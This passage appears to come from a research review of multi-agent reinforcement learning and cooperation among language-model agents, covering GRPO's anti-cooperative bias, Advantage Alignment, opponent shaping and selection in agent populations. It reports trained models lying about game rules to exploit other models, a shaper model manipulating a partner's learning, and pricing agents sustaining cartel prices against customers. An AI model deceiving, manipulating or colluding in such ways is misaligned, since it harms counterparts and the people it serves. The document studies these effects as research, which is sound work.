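Normally one attempt has no influence on the others' rewards. Their average is then just a benchmark, and subtracting it makes training less noisy without changing its expected direction. But if an attempt raises the others' rewards, it also raises the benchmark that it has to beat. The theorem says that GRPO trains each attempt, on average, to maximise

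own reward + α × (effect on the others' total reward), with α = −1/(*K* − 1).

Maximizing the group's total reward would require α = +1, and a purely selfish objective would have α = 0. GRPO's α is always negative, so it rewards an attempt for lowering the rewards of the others in its group. It is −1 for two attempts, −1/3 for four and −1/7 for eight. Larger groups bring α closer to the selfish value of zero but never make it positive.

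In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the reward favours answers that are good and varied. Two answers of quality 0.8 earn 2.4 each if they differ, but only 0.8 each if they are identical. GRPO subtracts the pair's average reward in either case, which leaves every answer with an advantage of zero, so the model doesn't learn to vary its answers.

The result is worse in a dilemma. Suppose the two attempts play Tennant and colleagues' game against each other and each is rewarded with its own payoff. The third column below gives GRPO's advantages. The last column applies the correction Gao and colleagues propose, for a model that currently cooperates half the time.

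| Choices | Payoffs | GRPO advantages | Corrected advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | +1, +1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 4 | −2, +2 | +1, −1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

GRPO can't distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection, and whenever the two attempts differ, it favours the defector. Replacing each payoff with the sum of both was meant to encourage cooperation, but it gives both attempts the same reward, so subtracting the average always leaves zero. The same happens at any group size if the whole group shares one reward.

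The correction, called Team-GRPO, credits each attempt with what it adds to the group:

advantage = total reward of the group − (*K*/(*K* − 1)) × total reward recomputed without that attempt.

The second term doesn't depend on the attempt being scored, so it can serve as a baseline without distorting the objective. With only two attempts, removing one leaves no pair to score, so the method instead subtracts an estimate of the expected total given the other attempt. In the table, that estimate is 5 when the other player cooperates (the average of 6 and 4) and 3 when it defects (the average of 4 and 2). In either case, cooperating produces a total one point above the estimate.

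Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, but not on social dilemmas. In one experiment, the model had to answer survey questions with a single letter and match the spread of opinion in a given country. With two attempts per question, GRPO pushed the model towards the majority answer and raised its error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered the error to 0.08. With eight attempts, GRPO's error was still 0.18. These results confirm the mathematics in a trained model, but whether Team-GRPO would make a reasoning model cooperate is untested.

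The theorem applies only when the compared attempts affect one another's rewards. Agents inside one Avalon-M1 organisation do, but Zarov and colleagues compare separate organisations, whose rewards don't affect one another, so their shared reward keeps its effect. Piche and colleagues also compare separate games. The theorem does apply when a researcher puts several copies of a model into one game and compares those copies with one another.

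### Rewarded for feeding a defector

With the right baseline, a summed reward still has the same weakness as a high welfare weight: it favours cooperating even with a partner who always defects. In Tennant and colleagues' game, cooperating with such a partner raises the total from 2 points a round to 4, but the partner gets all 4.

Withdrawing cooperation could raise the sum only if it led the partner to cooperate later, which would lift the total from 4 points to 6. To learn this, the model would have to meet partners who defect until someone punishes them, and its training would have to count payoffs from later rounds. Copies that all train on the sum soon learn to cooperate with one another, so they stop being such partners. Tit-for-tat isn't such a partner either, since it never keeps defecting against a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model, which had trained against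 tit-for-tat, kept cooperating after a random partner defected.

Piche and colleagues call an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. If the partner will never change, rewarding the agent for the group's total payoff penalises it for stopping.

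## Reinforcement learning that teaches reciprocity

An agent trained on the group's total payoff keeps helping a partner who always defects, while an agent trained on its own payoff usually ends up defecting. Piche and colleagues tried a method in which each agent still pursues its own payoff but learns to be generous only to partners who have treated it well. They tested it in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

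### Three games

The first game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt labels the options A and B and doesn't name the game, so that a model can't just recall how people play it.

In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, both players know all the values, and in every round they disagree about at least one kind of item. Each player claims a quantity of each. If the claims exceed the supply, the players share in proportion:

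amount received = supply × own claim / (own claim + partner's claim).

If two players claim 10 and 5 of ten hats, they receive 6.7 and 3.3 hats, in proportion to their claims. Players cooperate by leaving each item to the player who values it more.

In Trust-and-Split, players can also lie. They divide ten coins, and each privately draws rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then claims some coins, and both see the hands and claims before the next round. If they are honest about their hands and leave every coin to the winner, the winner scores 100 points and the other scores 0, so each averages 50 per round if they win equally often. If both claim all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

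When the player with the losing hand takes a coin, that player gains 1 point and the partner loses 10. In a single round, any welfare weight above 0.1 is therefore enough for the player to leave the coins alone. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, not defecting against a cooperator requires a weight of 2/3.

### Self-interested training ends in greed

Piche and colleagues first trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using a form of GRPO. Each model played against copies of itself, and each copy was rewarded only for its own payoff. Every family became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' scores started above 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection, and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight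 to greedy play. The trained agents claimed as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

The training counted payoffs from later rounds at only a small discount, so short-sightedness doesn't explain this. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for ten rounds earns 30 points and defecting earns 5 + 9 = 14, so a selfish learner should learn to cooperate. But these models trained against copies of themselves. If a copy doesn't reliably punish defection, defecting earns more, and once both copies have learned to defect, neither gains by cooperating.

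### A welfare weight that depends on the past

Opponent shaping is training that accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner does or learns. An early method, LOLA, calculates how the agent's behaviour would change the partner's next learning step. Piche and colleagues note that the computing resources LOLA needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. They adapted a less demanding method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues developed for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

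Advantage Alignment adds a second term to the usual advantage, so that agent 1's action in round *t* gets the credit

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ · *A*₂(*t*) · Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*),

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*, and

- *A*₁(*t*) is the agent's own advantage, or how much more it earned from round *t* onwards than the baseline;
- *A*₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage in the same round;
- γ, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count less;
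- β sets the strength of the added term, and β = 0 gives ordinary self-interested training.

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and there has been one earlier round. A generous act now gives the agent −0.5 and its partner +1. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was +2, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the added term is 0.9 × 1 × 1.8 = 1.62. If it was −2, the added term is −1.62. The table also shows a greedy act with the opposite effects.

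| Act | Own advantage | Partner's advantage | Credit after a good round | Credit after a bad round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | −0.5 | +1 | 1.12 | −2.12 |
| Greedy | +0.5 | −1 | −1.12 | 2.12 |

The added term makes a generous act more likely after good treatment and less likely after bad treatment. Without it, training would discourage generous acts in both cases.

The credit has the form of a player's own payoff plus *w* times its partner's, with

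*w* = βγ · Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*).

In the example, *w* is 1.62 after the good round and −1.62 after the bad one. A summed reward fixes *w* at 1 for every partner, but here it depends on how well the agent itself has done. When *w* is negative, harming the partner is rewarded. In the first round, *w* is zero because there is no past, so an agent learns to open with cooperation only if that raises its own later payoffs.

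Past advantage is a rough measure of how a partner has behaved, because it also reflects the agent's own choices. Piche and colleagues also found that when β was too large, agents could cheat by doing badly themselves, which increased the added term because two negative numbers have a positive product. They therefore used the smallest β that reliably kept agents from becoming greedy in each game, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

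### Why past and present are multiplied

Duque and colleagues derive the formula from two assumptions: each player learns to maximise its own return, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the return it expects from that action). A player can then influence its partner by changing the outcomes of the partner's actions.

Suppose the partner's action in round *k* helped the agent, so *A*₁(*k*) is positive. The agent benefits if the partner repeats that action, and the partner is more likely to repeat it if it earns more afterwards. So in each later round *t*, the agent should favour actions that go with a high *A*₂(*t*). If the partner's action hurt the agent, the agent should favour actions that make the partner earn less. Adding up these effects over all earlier rounds gives the formula, with one approximation: it ignores how raising the probability of one action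 lowers the probabilities of the others.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term has no effect when two players are already in equilibrium. This keeps established cooperation stable, but constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The method can therefore steer players away from greed while their behaviour still varies, but not once both always defect.

In their experiments, small networks learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, could not reproduce that result in any of six runs. They found no released code for the prisoner's dilemma experiment, so they rebuilt it. They had to guess the payoffs, so an unreported detail may explain the failure. The language-model version shares several authors with the original, but its code is public.

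### Comparable games and older opponents

In a ten-round conversation, every answer changes the prompts that follow, so sampling GRPO's usual group of answers at each turn would take too much computation. Piche and colleagues instead play *K* complete games with the same random seed, so that every game has the same hands or item values. An agent's advantage in round *t* is its discounted return from that round onwards minus the average return from the same round in the other *K* − 1 games. Training therefore doesn't mistake a lucky hand for a good decision, because every game in the group has that hand.

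The second addition is a buffer of past opponents. In half of the games, the agent plays an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. Each version is a LoRA adapter, so storing many of them takes little space.

The researchers removed the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives the average payoff per round, over three training runs, when trained agents played copies of themselves.

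| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without shared seeds | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the added term matters in all three games. In Split No-Comm, the buffer was decisive and the shared seeds made no difference, while the reverse was true in Trust-and-Split. The prisoner's dilemma deals nothing at random, so shared seeds have no effect there. These are self-play scores from few runs, and the full method's score in Split No-Comm varied by about 17 points between runs. The scores also don't show whether the buffer makes an agent harder to exploit, which would be a natural reason to use one.

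### Cooperators, defectors and reciprocators

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model without built-in reasoning, with eight training runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected.

The comparison partners in Split No-Comm were simple scripts. Trust-and-Split involves conversation, so the researchers trained its cooperators on the summed payoff and its defectors on their own payoff. Where a cell has two numbers, the first belongs to the player named first. The 127.5 for two cooperators follows from the game's rules.

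| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

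Training on the summed reward produced almost perfect cooperation in Trust-and-Split but almost no protection against defectors. Against a defector, the cooperators' earnings fell from 49.9 to 17.5, while the defector earned only 0.7 points more than players earn when both cooperate. The cooperators also earned less than their policy should give them, since a player who claims all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would average 25 against a defector. They must often have claimed too little when the coins were worth more to them, perhaps because the conversation had confused them about who should get the coins.

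Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation but avoids most of this loss. Its agents earned 26.2 against defectors, close to the 27.5 that defectors earn against each other. Against these agents, defectors also earned less than cooperators did (30.0 compared with 37.1), and other Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6.

In one example game, Bob claims too much, so Alice, the trained agent, claims greedily too in round 7. Bob then cooperates again, and Alice does the same by round 9.

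The averages combine runs with different outcomes. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended up greedy. If those two earned the payoff for mutual defection, the other six averaged about 46 in Trust-and-Split and 119 in Split No-Comm, much closer to the payoff for full cooperation.

The same correction suggests that the reciprocal agents exploit unconditional cooperators only in Split No-Comm, although the uncorrected results seem to show exploitation in both games. If the two greedy runs treated cooperators as the defectors did, the other six runs earned about 131 against the cooperators' 114 in Split No-Comm, and about 43 against 44 in Trust-and-Split. The method gives agents no reason to avoid exploiting partners who never retaliate, because each agent still maximises its own payoff and can't learn from past play to expect punishment from such partners.

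### A prompt that asks for tit-for-tat

Adding a sentence to the prompt would take far less compute than days of training. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game. In Trust-and-Split, for instance, cooperating meant being honest about its hand and claiming ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one. Defecting meant lying and claiming all ten.

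The prompt worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model only has to repeat a letter, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model first has to judge whether its partner's last claim was fair or its partner's message was true.

This comparison is weak evidence about today's best models, which might follow such an instruction easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so with a cooperative prompt in Hsing and colleagues' team game.

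### Training an agent to exploit

A fixed set of test partners may miss a weakness that a determined opponent would find, so Piche and colleagues trained new agents to earn as much as possible against one partner with frozen weights.

The first partner was GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open reasoning model from 2025, set to low reasoning effort. The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with no built-in reasoning. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS in Trust-and-Split, and the gap kept growing. One of its methods was to lie about the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS accepted this. In one printed example, it worked through the arithmetic without considering that its partner might be deceiving it. GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, was fooled by similar lies after about 150 steps, though the researchers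 ran that test only once.

A chain of thought therefore doesn't protect a model that trusts its partner's messages. The lie contradicts a well-known rule, so higher reasoning effort might have exposed it, but the researchers didn't test that.

They then trained attackers in the same way against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, and this time the attackers learned to cooperate. The same selfish training had made every model greedy in self-play, but the partner now reciprocated both greed and cooperation.

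This is the best evidence that the agents are hard to exploit, because the attackers were free to search for a weakness. But the attackers were small models trained with one method. A stronger attacker might find a lie that works, and Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee.

### Where the training fails

Two of the eight runs were greedy, which is a practical problem because a developer has to notice such runs before release. The researchers trace these runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed during play and those computed during training. The mismatch leads to faulty updates, which make the model's language drift until it often breaks the required answer format.

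With the settings that worked for Qwen, all three runs on Olmo3-7B in Trust-and-Split broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. Tuning the settings for Olmo might fix this, but so far all the successes come from a single model family, and none from a reasoning model.

Advantage Alignment also addresses a different cause of lost cooperation. It counteracts the greed that self-interested training produces, whereas Li and Shirado's models cooperated less when they reasoned before answering. A reasoning model might learn reciprocity more easily, since it can work out that retaliation would reduce what it gains from defecting. But it might also reason its way back to defection in a game it hasn't trained on. Piche and colleagues trained and tested their agents separately in each game, so their results show transfer to new partners but not to new games.

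### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

An agent that can influence how its partner learns can use that influence for purposes other than cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced ShapeLLM, which trains one copy of the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to influence how another learns. The models answer with a single token and no chain of thought. Over five 20-round episodes, the partner learns after each episode, while the shaper learns only after all five. The shaper learns from its total payoff, so its training also reflects how its moves changed the partner. It sees the partner's last move and a count of past outcomes, but not the partner's weights.

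In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each. When one was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 points and its partner 0.10, less than the partner could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, kept cooperating at a lower rate for a while so that its partner would continue to cooperate, and then gradually stopped.

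The same method also helped where the players' interests coincide. In a stag hunt, 90% of runs with two ordinary learners settled on the safe but low-scoring choice, for an average of 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96 points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM reached mutual cooperation only when that outcome gave the shaper its highest payoff. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but under that reward the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect.

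Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, produced agents that exploited an ordinary learner but cooperated with each other. DUOS searches for an update rule that earns an agent the most over a whole series of matches, rather than using a formula as Advantage Alignment does. The agents are tiny networks, not language models. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the DUOS agent ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

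Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training, which requires knowing payoffs that a competing company is unlikely to share. Once trained, a DUOS rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. But the rule that Lee and colleagues learned for a richer grid-world game was practically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, so DUOS is far from ready for language models.

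### Reciprocity from the choice of partners

Selfish training taught cooperation against a reciprocal partner, so the right mix of partners might make a special update rule unnecessary. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues tested this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), using small sequence models in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple scripts with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had.

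Under ordinary self-interested training, these agents learned to cooperate with each other. When they played only each other, or when they were told who their partner was, they ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps:

1. Facing many unknown partners, an agent learns to work out a partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it.
2. An agent that adapts can be pressured into cooperating by a partner that makes defection costly, so learning agents begin to pressure each other.
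3. When both apply this pressure, both become more cooperative.

They tested each step separately, which makes the explanation fairly convincing for these small models. It also fits a result from Piche and colleagues, whose agents stayed greedy when β was zero, even with a buffer of past opponents. Those opponents were earlier versions of the same greedy agent, so they were much less varied than random strategies. The recipe could suit language models well because they already adapt to what they see in a prompt, but these experiments didn't include any language models.

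The training partners have to be chosen carefully. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to set prices against one competing seller, rewarding the model for its own profit. When trained against copies of itself, the model learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level and ignored its rival. It learned to keep prices high against a tit-for-tat rival, and to match price cuts against a rival that often undercut it.

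Sellers trained against tit-for-tat and sellers trained against an undercutting rival can both charge the same high price and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit when paired with copies of themselves. To tell them apart, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price by 10%, and watched how the other responded. The seller trained against tit-for-tat didn't change its price, so the cut was profitable. It had learned not to provoke a partner who retaliates, but it hadn't learned to retaliate itself. The seller trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full and made it unprofitable, though only four of nine such runs reliably did this.

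The attackers that learned to cooperate with Advantage Alignment agents may also have failed to learn to punish defection. Their partners already punished it, so training gave the attackers no incentive to do so themselves. Two of these attackers might cooperate with each other but fail to retaliate against a defector. Forcing one player to defect in a copy of the game would show whether the other retaliates.

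Reinforcement learning also can't reward a response that a model hardly ever tries. A price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting the model and would have been profitable, but the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities and never learned to use them. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into one in ten of the model's responses during training, it learned to wage them, but mostly in situations similar to those where the researchers had forced them.

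Sellers who cooperate in this market form a cartel at their customers' expense. Reciprocity protects those customers no more than a welfare weight does.

### More than two players

All of these experiments have two players, which makes reciprocity simple because a player who suffers a defection knows whom to punish. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) is limited to two players for this reason.

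*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version of the Advantage Alignment formula for larger groups, which replaces the single partner's advantage with the sum of all the other players' advantages. The agent's own past still enters as one number, so the weight *w* is the same for every other player. If one member of a group of four defects and the agent does badly as a result, *w* also turns negative for the two who cooperated. In a public goods game, the agent couldn't single out the defector anyway, because withholding a contribution hurts everyone. But where the agent can help or harm one player at a time, such as by choosing whose requests to answer, it would need a separate weight for each partner, based on what that partner did.

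## Partners who change, compete or exploit

Many of the gains in cooperation appeared in self-play, which overstates success because a generous model meets only equally generous partners. The forward-looking adapter, for instance, worked in new games but was never tested against a partner without it. Self-play also hides whether a model responds to its partner or follows a fixed rule, because, as Huynh and colleagues point out, identical agents of one kind can make the same moves as identical agents of the other.

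Some harder tests pair a model with unfamiliar partners. Advantage Alignment agents, for example, played against agents that always defect. Others change the model's partner every round, so that no player can retaliate directly against a partner who betrayed them. The most demanding tests let strategies that earn higher payoffs spread through a population, much as users might drop an agent that earns them less than a neighbour's.

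### How a cooperator loses ground

Suppose that 90% of a large population always cooperates and 10% always defects. Agents meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If *x* is the share of cooperators, the average payoffs are

cooperator: 2*x*

defector: 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*.

A defector always earns one point more than a cooperator. At the start, cooperators earn 1.8 and defectors 2.8, and the population averages 1 + *x* = 1.9. Under replicator dynamics, each type's share grows in proportion to its payoff, so the cooperators' share becomes 0.9 × 1.8 / 1.9, or 85%. Over the next seven generations it falls to 78%, 69%, 56%, 41%, 23%, 9% and 1%. Every agent that switched to defecting gained by switching, yet the average payoff fell from 1.9 to about 1. Something similar happened to GPT-4o in CoopEval's unmodified games, where selection pushed it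 out.

Reciprocity makes the result depend on the starting mix. If matches last five rounds and cooperators play tit-for-tat, two cooperators earn 10 points each and two defectors earn 5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 4. If *x* is the share of tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat averages 4 + 6*x* and defection 5 + 2*x*, so tit-for-tat spreads if its share starts above a quarter and dies out if it starts below.

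### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, ran this kind of contest between strategies written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two 2024 models without built-in reasoning. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o turned the strategies into Python programs, so the models made no decisions during play. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

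The researchers then put 12 players into a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations:

1. Every player plays every other, drawing a random program from its attitude's 25 for each match.
2. One player, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff, produces a copy, which replaces a player chosen at random.
3. This repeats until all 12 players have the same attitude.

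If an attitude has no advantage, the percentage of runs in which it takes over should equal its starting percentage of players. That is 33% if each attitude starts with four players, and 67% for aggression if it starts with eight.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models. The table shows the percentage of runs in which aggression took over. The number before the slash is for a plain prompt, and the number after it is for plans the model criticised and rewrote.

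| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 19 | 16 / 28 | 66 / 49 | 59 / 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 16 | 15 / 37 | 36 / 50 | 41 / 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 23 | 24 / 29 | 12 / 59 | 60 / 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 21 | 20 / 36 | 24 / 56 | 61 / 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 27 | 31 / 32 | 36 / 62 | 63 / 66 |
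| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 4 | 14 / 25 | 22 / 28 | 52 / 60 |

From an equal start without noise, aggression always did worse than chance. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that the cooperative attitude won most runs in 10 of 12 combinations of newer model and prompt style. This result is weaker than it looks, because the cooperative and neutral programs behaved almost identically. In the 2025 experiment, both mostly played something like tit-for-tat.

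GPT-4o's cooperative programs lose their initial advantage when most players are aggressive. Against an aggressive program, another aggressive program earned 1.81 points a round and a cooperative one earned 1.55. Against a cooperative program, an aggressive program earned 2.09 and a cooperative one earned 3.00. With four players of each attitude, an aggressive player's payoffs against its 11 opponents add up to 22.8 and a cooperative player's to 27.2. When eight of the 12 players are aggressive, both totals are 21.4. Aggression won 66% of runs from that starting point, almost exactly its initial share of the players.

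Noise helped aggression in every comparison where the attitudes started in equal numbers. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise provides cover. A defection after a run of mutual cooperation must be deliberate in a noiseless match, but with noise it could be an accident, so the case for retaliating is weaker. In the worst condition, an aggressive majority with noise, aggression won 52% to 77% of runs with the newer models, but it exceeded the 67% expected by chance in only three of the 12 combinations.

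Letting a model rewrite its plan also helped aggressive players from an equal start. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was especially large when aggressive players began in the majority, and their takeovers rose from 12% to 59%. But the rewritten plans were less aggressive. Two of Claude's aggressive players earned 1.00 point a round from each other before the rewriting, which means both always defected, and 2.43 after it. Aggressive players succeeded partly by cooperating more, and a population they take over with rewritten plans is much better off than one of constant defectors.

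Differences between the newer models are harder to interpret, because each provider's model also wrote the code for its own plans. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code for four Chinese models. With the plain prompt, an equal start and no noise, aggression won in 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of runs.

Selection doesn't favour cooperation in every model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the higher-scoring half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations of a giving game, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. Selection may not be the only cause of these changes, since a model might also drift in one direction each time it writes new strategies.

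### Hundreds of agents

Reciprocity is harder in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at low reasoning effort, wrote strategies under either a collective or a selfish instruction. The games were a public goods game, a threshold game in which everyone benefits if at least half contribute, and a game with a shared resource that overuse can destroy.

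The researchers simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two instructions. In every generation, the users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looked at another user and copied that user's model and instruction with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the other user earned, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful neighbour half the time and a far more successful one at most 73% of the time, so luck plays a large part. The table shows the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible group total to 100% for the best.

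| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfishness took over in large groups in all three games. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance groupings of cooperators. If half the population is collective, a collective agent has a one in eight chance that its three companions are all collective, and such groups earn a lot. With 63 companions, the chance is practically zero. In the public goods game, the temptation to contribute nothing also grew with group size. The pool always doubled, so a contributed point returned half a point to the giver in a group of four but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64.

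Excess generosity undermined cooperation in the threshold game. Once half the group has contributed, further contributions are wasted, but agents with collective strategies kept contributing. Selfish agents in such groups could defect and earn more without harming anyone, which gave users a reason to switch to them. As selfish agents became more common, groups began to miss the threshold.

These results seem to contradict cooperation's success among Zúñiga Bolívar's 12 players. That study leaves open whether population size or the copying rule explains the difference. The games are a likely reason, because a program in a two-player match can withdraw cooperation from a defector without hurting anyone else. Aggression therefore seems most likely to spread when most players are already aggressive, when it can be mistaken for error, or when groups are too large and anonymous for players to single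 out a defector.

### Four ways to change the rules

Tewolde and colleagues left their six models' selfish goal alone and changed the game around them, using four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players keep meeting and see each other's recent moves.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round and see their partners' recent record. A fuller version adds the records of the partners' earlier partners.
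- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator's plan is public and depends on how many players delegate.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone, so delegating can't leave a player exploited. A good contract might make a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating becomes the better move whatever the other player does.

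Each score below is an average across four dilemmas, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models with higher payoffs gained population share. The researchers could not calculate this last average for reputation.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
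| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Much of the cooperation gained from repeated play disappeared when partners changed every round, even though the models could see how each new partner had behaved. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Against a partner who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time.

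The fuller record lowered the score, although in theory it should help because it can reveal whether a partner's defection was exploitation or deserved punishment. Showing fewer past rounds raised cooperation under reputation, which fits the harm that long histories did in *The Memory Curse*. Making future rounds less likely also raised cooperation, even though it should weaken any reason to protect a reputation, so the models don't seem to have understood what a reputation was for.

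Selection made cooperation nearly complete under the other three mechanisms, although it had reduced cooperation in the unmodified games. Part of this improvement came from removing weak players. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation, partly because it often failed to delegate, and its share shrank. Selection acted only on the six models, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone entered an agent built to exploit the mechanism, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work.

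### Goodwill or enforcement

Tewolde and colleagues object that prompts and fine-tuning depend on well-meaning users or providers to apply them, which their own mechanisms do not. Better wording wouldn't remove this dependence, because in the one-shot population above, anyone who deleted the cooperative instruction would gain a point per game.

But someone has to be able to impose the new rules. A contract needs someone to collect the payment, a mediator has to keep to its published plan, and a reputation system needs records that players can't fake. An employer or an online marketplace could provide this for the agents on its own system. When agents from two companies meet once on the open internet, there may be nobody to do it. Repetition needs no enforcement as long as the same partners keep meeting.

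A model's disposition still matters when the rules change. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each kind of mechanism, but universal defection, with every contract rejected, is also an equilibrium. A model that expects good faith may be more likely to reach the cooperative equilibrium. Willis and colleagues call for institutions to support cooperation in large groups, and propose testing whether cooperative default prompts would change the final outcomes in their populations.

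### Shuffled partners, models and people

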